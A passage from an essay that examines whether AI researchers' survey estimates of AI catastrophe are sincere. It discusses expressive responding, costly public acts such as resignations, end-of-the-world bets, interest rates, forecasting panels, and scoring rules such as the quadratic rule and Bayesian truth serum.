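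Marinovic and colleagues also found that the anonymous forecasts were more spread out than the Business Week ones, and suggested that anonymous forecasters might be exaggerating more. But the wider spread could just as easily mean that anonymous forecasters were more sincere, since people who privately expect something unusual may feel freer to say so when nobody can blame them.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023) devised a sharper test in *Biased Surveys*. A forecaster who wants to stand out should give too little weight to news that everyone has, such as the average forecast from the previous round, and too much to her own analysis. The anonymous Philadelphia forecasters did this. The Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it keeps private for five years, showed no such pattern. The explanation is that the Philadelphia forecasters also take part in surveys that publish their names, and it is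 convenient to send the same number to both. Marinovic and colleagues had also heard this from people in the industry.

So anonymity may not produce honest answers from people who already have a public number to repeat. A few well-known AI researchers do, and they would probably give an anonymous survey the same figure they give in interviews. But most conference authors have never published a probability of AI catastrophe.

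Expressive responding doesn't need an audience, unlike the strategic reporting that the economists studied. Hiding partisans' answers did little to narrow the differences between them. The claim about anonymity therefore holds for any researcher who favors one side and enjoys expressing support for it.

Experts can be influenced by their group too. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, 2023) matched economists in the Wall Street Journal's forecasting survey to their voter registrations and political donations. Relative to Republicans' forecasts, Democrats' growth forecasts were 0.4 percentage points higher when a Democrat was president than when a Republican was. These economists forecast under their own names in a profession that rewards accuracy, so they had some incentive to be accurate, and their partisan tilt is more likely to reflect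 biased beliefs than a show of support for their party. AI safety researchers who give high estimates could likewise be sincere, even if their group has influenced what they believe.

### Which way expression would push

People who accuse AI insiders of insincerity usually suspect them of overstating the danger. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings, and warning that AI could wipe out civilisation also makes it sound capable of commercial tasks such as answering customers' emails.

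Serazio's study of more than seventy television advertisements for AI fits this idea less well. The advertisements' themes were entrepreneurship and efficiency, so companies paying to win over the public seem to promise help with ordinary tasks. Investors may respond to grander promises.

The sales motive should have little effect on an anonymous survey. One respondent among 2,778 cannot move a share price, and many ESPAI respondents work at universities. If the sales motive mattered, people in industry should give higher probabilities than academics. But ESPAI found the same median for AI catastrophe in both groups, and Field's industry participants were slightly more likely than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated.

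Loyalty to worried colleagues, or a wish for standing among them, is a more plausible reason to overstate the risk in private. But researchers also have reasons to understate it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his post in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* and report that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly worried over several months of conversations. Such conversations are hard to check, and people who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. If Coxon is right, though, public statements from AI companies understate how much risk the speakers see, which is the reverse of what the sales theory predicts.

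Employers can push in either direction. Marinovic and colleagues review research on stock analysts, whose banks often profit from rosy forecasts. Analysts with a record of optimism have had more successful careers, even after allowing for accuracy. In the model that Marinovic and colleagues use for such cases, the slant in a forecast is proportional to

τ / (τ + ν)

where τ is the precision of the forecaster's private information and ν is the precision of what the public already knows. If the two are equal, the ratio is one half. If the public knows almost nothing, it approaches 1, and the slant is about twice as large. The model assumes that the outcome eventually becomes known, so it applies only loosely to extinction, but it makes sense that people can slant a forecast more easily when there is little public evidence to contradict them. For an AI company's employee, the profitable slant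 depends on what the company wants. One that is trying to reassure regulators would prefer low numbers, while one that is selling itself as the responsible developer might not mind high ones.

Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced AI at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. That could be because they know more. But they probably also own more shares, which would matter if the sales theory is right, and Lamont's established economists suggest that people with secure reputations can risk making radical forecasts.

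In party politics, it is usually obvious which answer a respondent would give to show support for their side. Among AI researchers answering expressively, some would be showing support for caution and others for progress. The table shows what might happen in a group of five invented researchers if the two sceptical ones and the two worried ones exaggerated in opposite directions.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | Mean |
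|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence (%) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5% | 7.6% |
| Answer (%) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 50 | 5% | 16% |

The median does not change, but the mean more than doubles, because the sceptics cannot lower their answers below zero, while the worried researchers have plenty of room to raise theirs. Similarly, Gemmi and Valchev estimated that the economists' real disagreement was 20% to 80% smaller than their published forecasts implied, even though the average forecast was very accurate. If expressive responding has distorted the ESPAI results in both directions, the published mean of about 16% is less reliable than the median.

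### What a 5% credence would require

Sceptics argue that AI researchers do not really believe their survey answers, because they do not act on them. Thousands of researchers put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% or 10%, yet they keep building AI, take out thirty-year mortgages and pay into pensions. Many have never written about the danger. By contrast, an engineer who thought a bridge had a 5% chance of collapsing would refuse to open it, and a parent who thought so would not drive her children across it.

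The comparison leaves out how little one researcher can change. Suppose 20,000 people, roughly the number ESPAI invited in 2023, contribute equally to a 5% risk, and that if one of them left, her share of the risk would disappear. Her resignation would reduce the risk by 5% divided by 20,000, or 2.5 in a million. American regulators assume that people will pay about $10 to reduce their own risk of death by one in a million. At that rate, leaving her career would be worth $25 to her, or $50 if she put the total risk at 10%.

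For an impartial altruist, hardly any salary could justify staying, because the same reduction of 2.5 in a million saves 20,000 lives on average among eight billion people. A selfish researcher with the same credence would have almost no reason to leave. Most people are somewhere in between, so staying in a job is poor evidence of what they believe unless we also know how much they would give up for strangers.

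Even the altruist might stay in her job, because resigning would achieve very little if her employer would replace her within a month, and could do harm if she thinks her replacement would be less careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes this reasoning inside the leading companies, where researchers see the hazard but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. That belief is convenient for a well-paid person, but it makes staying consistent with sincerely believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

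Savings are no better as a test. Suppose a researcher has $100,000 to divide between the present and her old age, and would split it evenly if she were sure to live. If each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, a common assumption in economics, the share she should spend now is 1 / (1 + s), where s is her chance of surviving to old age. If AI catastrophe is the only threat to her life and she gives it a 5% chance, she should save $48,718 instead of $50,000. At 10% she should save $47,368. These differences are too small to notice by looking at her pension. Americans in their forties save even though ordinary causes kill more than one in ten 40-year-olds before they reach 67.

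A researcher's other beliefs about AI would affect her retirement savings more than her belief about catastrophe. ESPAI respondents gave a mean probability of 23% to an extremely good outcome, and she would hardly need a pension if AI made everyone rich. But she would have more reason to save if she expected AI to take her job before that happened.

Whether researchers read about the risk is a better test of their sincerity than whether they resign over it, because reading takes so little effort. A researcher who thinks her own field has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe could spend an afternoon finding out why people expect one. Yet most of Field's participants had at best heard of instrumental convergence, which any introduction to the subject explains. Still, people neglect important subjects when they feel unable to influence them, as many voters do. Where the neglect does count against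 a 5% answer, it is better evidence that the researcher improvised the answer than that she gave it to show support for the worried camp, since a loyal supporter would probably have picked up the camp's vocabulary.

The charge of inconsistency is strongest against a researcher at a leading company who makes models more capable, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, says she cares about humanity as a whole, and believes that leaving would help. Her work and her stated views are hard to reconcile. The number of such researchers is unknown, and few of them can have answered the 2023 ESPAI.

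### What three public acts cost

In 2026 some employees of AI companies did act on their warnings, or at least put their names to them. The table lists what they gave up or risked by doing so.

| | What it cost | What the person kept or gained | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's resignation | His job, and Anthropic shares that were two months from becoming his | Shares in OpenAI and a very large audience | None |
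| Hubinger's public estimate | No known penalty, though he criticised his own employer's readiness | His job | More than 10% within a decade |
| The employees' statement | A public signature | The company of senior executives who also signed | None |

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he announced that he was leaving Anthropic and, according to Stanciuc, the industry. He wrote in his post that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Mills (2026), in an interview for *Scoop*, that he had left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

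That counts against the crudest version of the sales theory but doesn't rule it out. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work, and a belief that AI is immensely powerful could raise the value of every company in the industry. But he also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which seems unlikely to attract investors.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for ensuring that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, acts as intended, and was not clearly on track to find one. The second remark was probably riskier for him to make, because he was admitting that work in his own area was falling short, while a figure above 10% is unremarkable in AI safety circles.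 The admission may also have helped him, since a lack of progress is an argument for giving his field more money.

His employer does not seem to have minded much. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Speaking out also became easier as others joined in, which fits Kuran's account of how hidden opinions come out. Marks had backed the warning almost at once, and by 10 September *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) was reporting that Paul Christiano, a co-author of an influential early paper on AI safety, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The later statements are therefore weaker evidence of determination than the first one, although not necessarily less sincere.

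Earlier, in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned of "a real risk" that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The statement gives no probability and does not mention extinction. Its signatories did not promise to stop or slow anything themselves.

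Signing carried little risk for most of the signatories, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, and employees rarely get into trouble for agreeing with their bosses. At Anthropic, refusing might have been more awkward than signing. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many employees privately fear a catastrophe. However, the request fits the explanation researchers give for staying in their jobs, since someone who won't stop alone but would like everyone to be able to slow down together would ask for this.

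### Why a costly act can still be a signal

A signal that requires a sacrifice is still not a plain report of belief. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that such a signal can reveal a hidden quality when the sacrifice is greater for people who lack the quality. Coxon's resignation meets this condition fairly well, because someone who thought AI was harmless would lose the same job and shares without the relief of leaving work he considered dangerous. The resignation is therefore good evidence that Coxon takes the danger seriously.

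A public resignation isn't conclusive evidence of sincere belief, because it can bring other rewards. One resignation announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, and some communities honour people who make sacrifices for the cause. For example, a novice who gives away her property on entering a convent shows her commitment, and the other nuns will trust her more for it. Her sacrifice signals membership, but it is probably sincere too.

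A researcher's sacrifice also doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is. A person with strict principles might resign over a 1% chance of AI catastrophe, while a more easy-going colleague might stay despite believing the chance is 30%. Some people would leave even if they were certain it would make no difference, because they want no part in the work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, so that everyone would know that others saw the need as well. He meant his signature as a signal, and there is no reason to doubt that it was also sincere.

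Employees who stayed provide much weaker evidence than the one who resigned. Suppose half of a company's staff put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that 1% of those people resign over it and nobody else does. Anyone who resigns must then be from the worried half, but the chance that a person who stays is worried falls only from 50% to 49.7%. Critics who treat the small number of resignations as proof of disbelief are assuming that most believers would resign, and what one person stands to gain or lose by resigning gives little reason to expect that.

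### Where the analogy holds

The four claims fare differently depending on who is answering. These are judgements from thin evidence, not measurements.

| | Does the view mark membership? | Would an anonymous survey be an occasion to express it? | Likely direction | Does conduct contradict an answer of 5% or 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with little interest in AI risk | Probably not | They have little to express | None | Only in that they have read so little |
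| AI safety researchers | Probably | Yes | Up | No, since they work on the problem |
| Committed sceptics | Probably | Yes, if they take part | Down | They rarely give such answers |
| Capability researchers at leading companies | For some | Yes, though public statements would serve them better | Either | For some at 10% or more |

The sceptic's argument that answers signal loyalty is strongest for AI safety researchers, who belong to a recognisable group and have a reason to give high estimates. But they are a small part of the ESPAI sample. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject also gave a median estimate of 5%, and they were probably improvising more than showing loyalty to a group.

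No published experiment appears to have offered a random half of a group of AI researchers money for truthful extinction estimates and compared their answers with those of the other half. Without one, the partisan studies can give only a rough idea of how large the effect might be. On ESPAI's long-run question, 57.8% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If nobody was understating, the median would fall below 5% if slightly more than 13.5% of those people privately believed less than 5%. In the study of the inauguration photographs, about 11% of Republicans seem to have given an answer they knew to be false. If the same share of the AI researchers who answered 5% or more privately believed less than 5%, 51.4% of all respondents would still believe the chance was at least 5%. The median would then stay at or above 5% by a narrow margin, but this calculation uses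 a rate taken from one of the most heated loyalties in American life.

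## Bets and scoring rules when extinction leaves nobody to pay

Researchers can pay people for accurate answers only if they can find out what the right answer was. The teams that paid partisans could look up the unemployment rate, but a team paying AI researchers for accurate probabilities of extinction would have to wait to see whether humanity died out, and if it did, nobody could pay or collect. People have tried to get around this by paying the pessimist in advance, inferring beliefs from bond prices, and asking about smaller disasters that leave survivors.

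### How a scoring rule rewards the truth

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain has not made a mistake if it rains, so a survey team cannot simply pay her for being right. It can use a proper scoring rule instead, a payment formula under which she expects to earn most by reporting her true credence. The best-known one is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If she reports the probability q, she receives

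payment = a − b × (x − q)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a and b are fixed sums of money. If her true credence is p, she expects

a − b × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

Multiplying out the square bracket gives q² − 2pq + p, which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her report has no effect on p(1 − p). The other term, (q − p)², is zero if she reports p and positive otherwise, so she expects to earn most by telling the truth.

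The table shows the payments when a and b are both $100 and her credence is 30%.

| Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $70 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $75 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $79 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |

Under the quadratic rule, a small lie costs very little. A researcher who privately thinks 1% but writes 5% loses 100 × 0.04², or 16 cents, on average. If siding with worried colleagues is worth more to her than that, she will still write 5%. The survey team would have to raise b to $3,125 to make the same lie cost $5. The quadratic rule is therefore weakest at the low probabilities that matter most in the argument about extinction. The logarithmic rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. It penalizes errors near zero relatively more, but the penalty for writing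 0% and being wrong is unlimited.

The proof also assumes that people try to maximise their expected payment. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this on undergraduates in Pittsburgh. They told each student the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, say 8 in 10, and asked the student to report that chance. A version of the quadratic rule used the answer to set the student's chance of winning $8, so that even people who dislike risk should have told the truth. All the students read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. A group that could also see how each possible answer would affect their chance of winning gave a false number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% in a group that could not.

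Showing students the figures moved their answers towards 50%. A student who truthfully reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because blue is much less likely than red, but giving up 5 points to gain 15 can look worthwhile. Some students said they had stayed at or near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning with either urn. When Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that worked out the overall chance, 32.5% of reports were still false. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed many such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful answers.

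The same temptation could badly distort answers about rare events. If someone believes 1% but reports 11%, her chance of winning rises from 2% to 21% if the event happens, and falls only from 99.99% to 98.79% if it doesn't. The students' known probabilities ran from 20% to 80%, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would exaggerate small probabilities in this way. AI researchers may also be harder to tempt than undergraduates, since many of them train their models with the logarithmic rule. But a survey team would be wise to tell respondents only that honest answers give them the best chance of winning, and to show the formula only to those who ask, as one of the 60 students who did not see the figures did.

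### When only survivors can collect

Suppose a survey team offers AI researchers the quadratic payment for their probability of human extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, x is 0 and a researcher or her heirs receive a − bq². If humanity dies out, money is worth nothing to her, whatever the formula gives. The expected value of the offer is therefore

(1 − p) × (a − bq²)

Her credence p now affects how much the offer is worth to her, but not which answer is best. Because bq² can only reduce the payment, her best report is q = 0 for any p below 1. If a and b are both $100 and humanity survives, a researcher who was 90% sure of extinction gets $19 for reporting honestly and $100 for reporting 0%. Every other proper scoring rule has the same problem, because it pays less for a higher reported probability when the event doesn't happen, and that is the only case in which she can be paid.

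A team that repeated the partisan experiments with this payment could easily misread the results. If answers fell, the team might conclude that the unpaid answers had been inflated, when sincere researchers had an equally good reason to lower theirs. The most worried would have the strongest reason, because an honest answer of 50% gives up $25 in the surviving world, while an honest 5% gives up only 25 cents. Anyone who suspected worried researchers of exaggerating would therefore see the pattern they expected, even if nobody had exaggerated.

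The main surveys also count permanent disempowerment as AI catastrophe, and some people might live through that. Let s be the share of her catastrophe probability in which the researcher could still receive the money and enjoy it as much as she would today. By the same algebra, her best report is

q = ps / (1 − p + ps)

The scoring rule rewards a forecaster for honestly reporting her credence in catastrophe on the assumption that she will be able to spend the payment, rather than her overall credence, p. Let s be the probability that she can spend the payment if a catastrophe happens. If p is 10% and s is one half, she should report 5.3%. If s is 1, she should report the full 10%, and if s is zero, she should report zero.

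### Paying the pessimist first

A bet on the end of the world can work if the pessimist gets the money at the start. *Betting on bad futures* describes this idea, which the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The pessimist can spend the money before an agreed date, and if the world still exists then, she pays back more than she received.

The economist Bryan Caplan announced such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Under the detailed terms, Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". The bet is therefore narrower than the survey questions,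 since Yudkowsky would still owe the money if people were alive but permanently disempowered. A researcher whose 5% consisted mostly of disempowerment would have hardly any reason to take Yudkowsky's side.

Suppose a researcher can earn a 3% real return elsewhere, so that $100 today is worth as much to her as $147 in 13 years. She will have to repay $200 only if humanity survives, which she thinks has a probability of 1 − p. The bet is worth taking if

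(1 − p) × 200 < 147

which means that p must be more than about 27%. Someone who sincerely believes 5% should turn the bet down, and so should someone who believes 20%.

More generous terms would not help much in telling researchers apart. A researcher with a 5% credence in extinction should agree to repay up to $155, an interest rate of 3.4% a year, and one with a 1% credence up to $148, or 3.1% a year. Two banks' rates for the same loan can differ by more than that.

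For many people, a credence of 27% is not high enough either. If the researcher has $100 in savings, she can spend that instead. She enjoys the money just as much now, and if the world survives she is $147 poorer instead of $200. This is better than the bet whether her credence is 1% or 99%. The same goes for anyone who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Caplan likewise regards the bet primarily as a wager that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Refusing it therefore shows almost nothing about a person's credence, and someone with no savings might accept because she needs the cash.

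The odds also depend on trust. Yudkowsky might go bankrupt or refuse to pay, and Caplan has to allow for that risk just as he would for extinction, since either would leave him unpaid. Even a lender who was certain that humanity would survive should refuse these terms if he saw more than a 27% chance of default. The two men tried to reduce the risk by agreeing that the debt would pass to Yudkowsky's main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

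The bet also depends on what the money will be worth when it is paid. A payment that arrives a week before a disaster is nearly useless, so the pessimist needs hers early, and the optimist has to wait years for his. If AI goes well, the pessimist may be so rich by 2030 that $200 means little to her. If she expects that wealth to make a dollar in 2030 worth less than about 73% of what it would otherwise be worth to her, she should take the bet even if she gives extinction no chance.

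The terms are harsher in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run, the break-even credence in doom is about 44%. Colbourn has put the chance of doom at around 90% if human-level AI arrives, so the bet fits what he says he believes. But he had also accepted a larger bet, which his opponent described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. In the comments there, Colbourn agreed that part of the bet's value was in publicly defending a radical idea, and thought a smaller sum would have had less impact. He may well be sincere, but a bet made partly for publicity is open to the same doubt as a survey answer.

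Caplan adds that he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that doomers obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This argument has some force against people who expect extinction by 2030, although most lenders want monthly repayments that begin long before then. It has no force against the median researcher, because a 5% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century is about 0.05% a year, which would justify paying only about 0.05 percentage points more in interest.

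### What interest rates can show

If enough people expected to die before they could spend their savings, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to work out what investors expect from AI. In the simplest version of their argument, the real interest rate is

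r = ρ + g/σ

where g is the growth rate of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to shift their spending between years, and ρ is their impatience. A yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience and adds to ρ. Explosive growth also raises the rate, because people who expect to be rich have little reason to save. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

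Long-term real rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms.

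The median researcher's credence would be too small to detect in such figures. If every investor gave extinction a 5% chance over the next 30 years, the formula would add only 0.17 percentage points to the interest rate. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would add at least one percentage point to ten-year rates if investors shared it. Interest rates might therefore show whether investors agree with the most worried people in the industry, but they can't show whether AI researchers meant it when they wrote 5%, since few investors are AI researchers.

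Investors' reactions to AI news have also not followed the simple theory, which predicts that news of faster progress should raise yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major models. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than a tenth of a percentage point, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 dates when users of the forecasting site Metaculus brought forward their median date for general AI.

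Taken at face value, the falls would mean investors became less worried about extinction, less hopeful about a world of plenty, or more pessimistic about ordinary growth. If the first two explained everything, each release would have cut the yearly probability of such an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, or nearly 3 points over the 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi consider that surprisingly large, and one of their tests also counts against this explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone should move both prices in the same proportion. The ratio of the two prices shifted for long-term bonds, so something else must have changed as well.

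One possible explanation is that AI could lower interest rates by changing who gets rich. The economist Caleb Maresca, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may end up poorer. Maresca's result does not contradict Chow and colleagues, who found that a higher risk of death raises interest rates in every model they examined. But if AI can also push rates down through the distribution of wealth, investors may be quite afraid of catastrophe even when rates are low.

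### Smaller disasters that leave someone to pay

Forecasters can collect winnings on a disaster that most people survive. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament that Karger's team reported on in 2023, has asked a regular panel, known as LEAP, questions about AI since June 2025. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the early results.

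The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of its ninth wave of questions, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035.

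Another question was about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. Their median answers were:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
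| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute writes questions it can check later to see whose forecasts prove accurate. Its account of the ninth wave doesn't describe how it pays or scores panel members, so readers can't assume that members had money at stake when they gave these numbers.

One of the panel's earlier forecasts shows how scoring could work. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The most confident quarter gave at least 81% and the least confident quarter 30% or less. If the institute counts Claude's part in the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis as substantial help, the quadratic rule with a and b at $100 would pay $84 for an answer of 60%, $96 for 81% and $51 for 30%. A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill,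 but scores from dozens of events would be strong evidence.

Even when a forecast can be checked, its score can depend on a detail of the question's wording. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had foreseen the intervention would have received no credit for it.

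The greater difficulty is inferring a researcher's credence in extinction from her forecast of a harm that people can check. If AI wiped out humanity before 2050, that would also be an event in which AI killed at least 50 people. Her credence in extinction by then is therefore her credence in such an event multiplied by the chance she gives to extinction by 2050 if one occurs. Suppose two researchers both put the first number at 62%, but one puts the second at 8% and the other at 0.08%. Their credences in extinction are then about 5% and about 1 in 2,000. Both would receive the same payment for the checkable forecast, and either could exaggerate the second number without losing money.

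The panel's written explanations suggest that the smaller disaster would not settle what people disagree about, which makes the problem more serious. Some members doubted that a catastrophe would reach a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier accidents to lead to protective rules. An accident that killed 50 people might lead them to lower their estimate of the larger risk, while a pessimist could see it as a sign of what was coming.

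Researchers could get closer to the extinction question by paying for forecasts about the death of a tenth of humanity, since most such catastrophes would leave survivors who could be paid. But as a question gets closer to extinction, fewer of its bad outcomes leave anyone to enjoy the payment, so the probability that pays best to report falls further below the one the forecaster believes.

### A vote in December 2030

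LEAP has also asked a question that no official statistic can settle. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days. Panel members then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

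The institute's first report presented the 23% as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress. Readers objected that a scenario can be the closest match without having come true, and that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. One forecaster might be certain that the world in 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance that progress is so obviously rapid that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Both would answer 23%, but only the second gives a 23% chance to unmistakably rapid progress. In November 2025 the institute corrected the report to describe the figure as an expected share of the panel.

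In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the forecasting company Good Judgment complained that another of the institute's summaries, this one of the fifth wave, made superforecasters sound more bullish about AI than the full report did.

If the institute used the quadratic rule to pay members based on the 2030 vote, they would do best by reporting the vote share they expect on average. This would reward honesty about how colleagues will vote, but give members no separate reason to be honest about how fast AI will progress.

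Since no panel could vote after an extinction, the institute could have one vote beforehand on how likely extinction looks, and pay people for predicting that vote. This would score them against other people's opinions instead of events, as Bayesian truth serum and reciprocal scoring do in more elaborate ways.

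## Payment rules that need no outcome

If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to pay, so a survey team cannot score forecasts of extinction against events. It can instead compare each answer with everyone else's as soon as the survey closes. Paying people for agreeing with the majority would encourage them to give whatever answer they thought was popular. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, proposed a rule that can also reward minority opinions in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). It pays for answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted.

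### Scoring an answer by surprise

Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each possible answer. Her score is

score = ln(x_k / y_k) + α × Σ x_j × ln(p_j / x_j)

Here k is the answer she chose, x_k is the fraction of respondents who chose it, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. Her own prediction for answer j is p_j, the sum runs over the possible answers, and α is a positive number that the survey team sets. The part before the plus sign, the information score, rewards her for choosing a surprisingly common answer. The rest penalizes her for inaccurate predictions and is zero if her predictions are exactly right.

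Suppose a team asks AI researchers whether their probability of AI catastrophe is at least 10%. Everyone predicts that 25% will say "yes", and 40% do. "Yes" then scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and "no" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. "No" loses points even though most people chose it, because respondents had expected it to be even more common. If α is 1, everyone also loses 0.05 as a prediction penalty, and all the scores add up to zero, so the rule moves points from one group to the other.

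### Why honesty can be the best reply

The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% or more is herself one example of that view, and has presumably seen evidence that others have seen too. She should therefore predict a higher share of "yes" answers than a sceptic would, and a higher share than the average prediction.

Suppose that researchers all start out thinking their field is equally likely to be worried, with 60% of its members at 10% or more, or calm, with only 20%. A researcher who is at 10% or more herself should now think the field is probably worried, with a chance of 75%, and should predict that 50% will say "yes". One who is below 10% should give the worried field a chance of one in three and predict 33%. If everyone else is truthful, these are the information scores they can expect:

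| Researcher's own credence | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Below 10% | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth as long as the others are honest, so truth-telling is an equilibrium.

Prelec's proof assumes enough respondents that one person's answer hardly changes the totals, which would be true of ESPAI. It also assumes that respondents start with the same view of how opinion in the field might be distributed (a common prior), and that their expectations differ only because each treats their own opinion as evidence of what others think. That is doubtful for AI researchers. A worried researcher surrounded by sceptics may think of herself as an exception and expect few people to say "yes", while a sceptic at a safety organisation may expect nearly everyone to say it. Finally, each respondent must believe that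 the others are answering truthfully, but whether respondents do so is the question in dispute.

Publishing the results of earlier surveys weakens the incentive further, because the rule works best when people are unsure what their colleagues think. Anyone can look up that 38% of ESPAI respondents in 2023 gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If everyone predicted 38% the next time and 38% gave that answer again, both answers would score zero, and respondents would gain nothing by being honest.

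### What psychologists admitted

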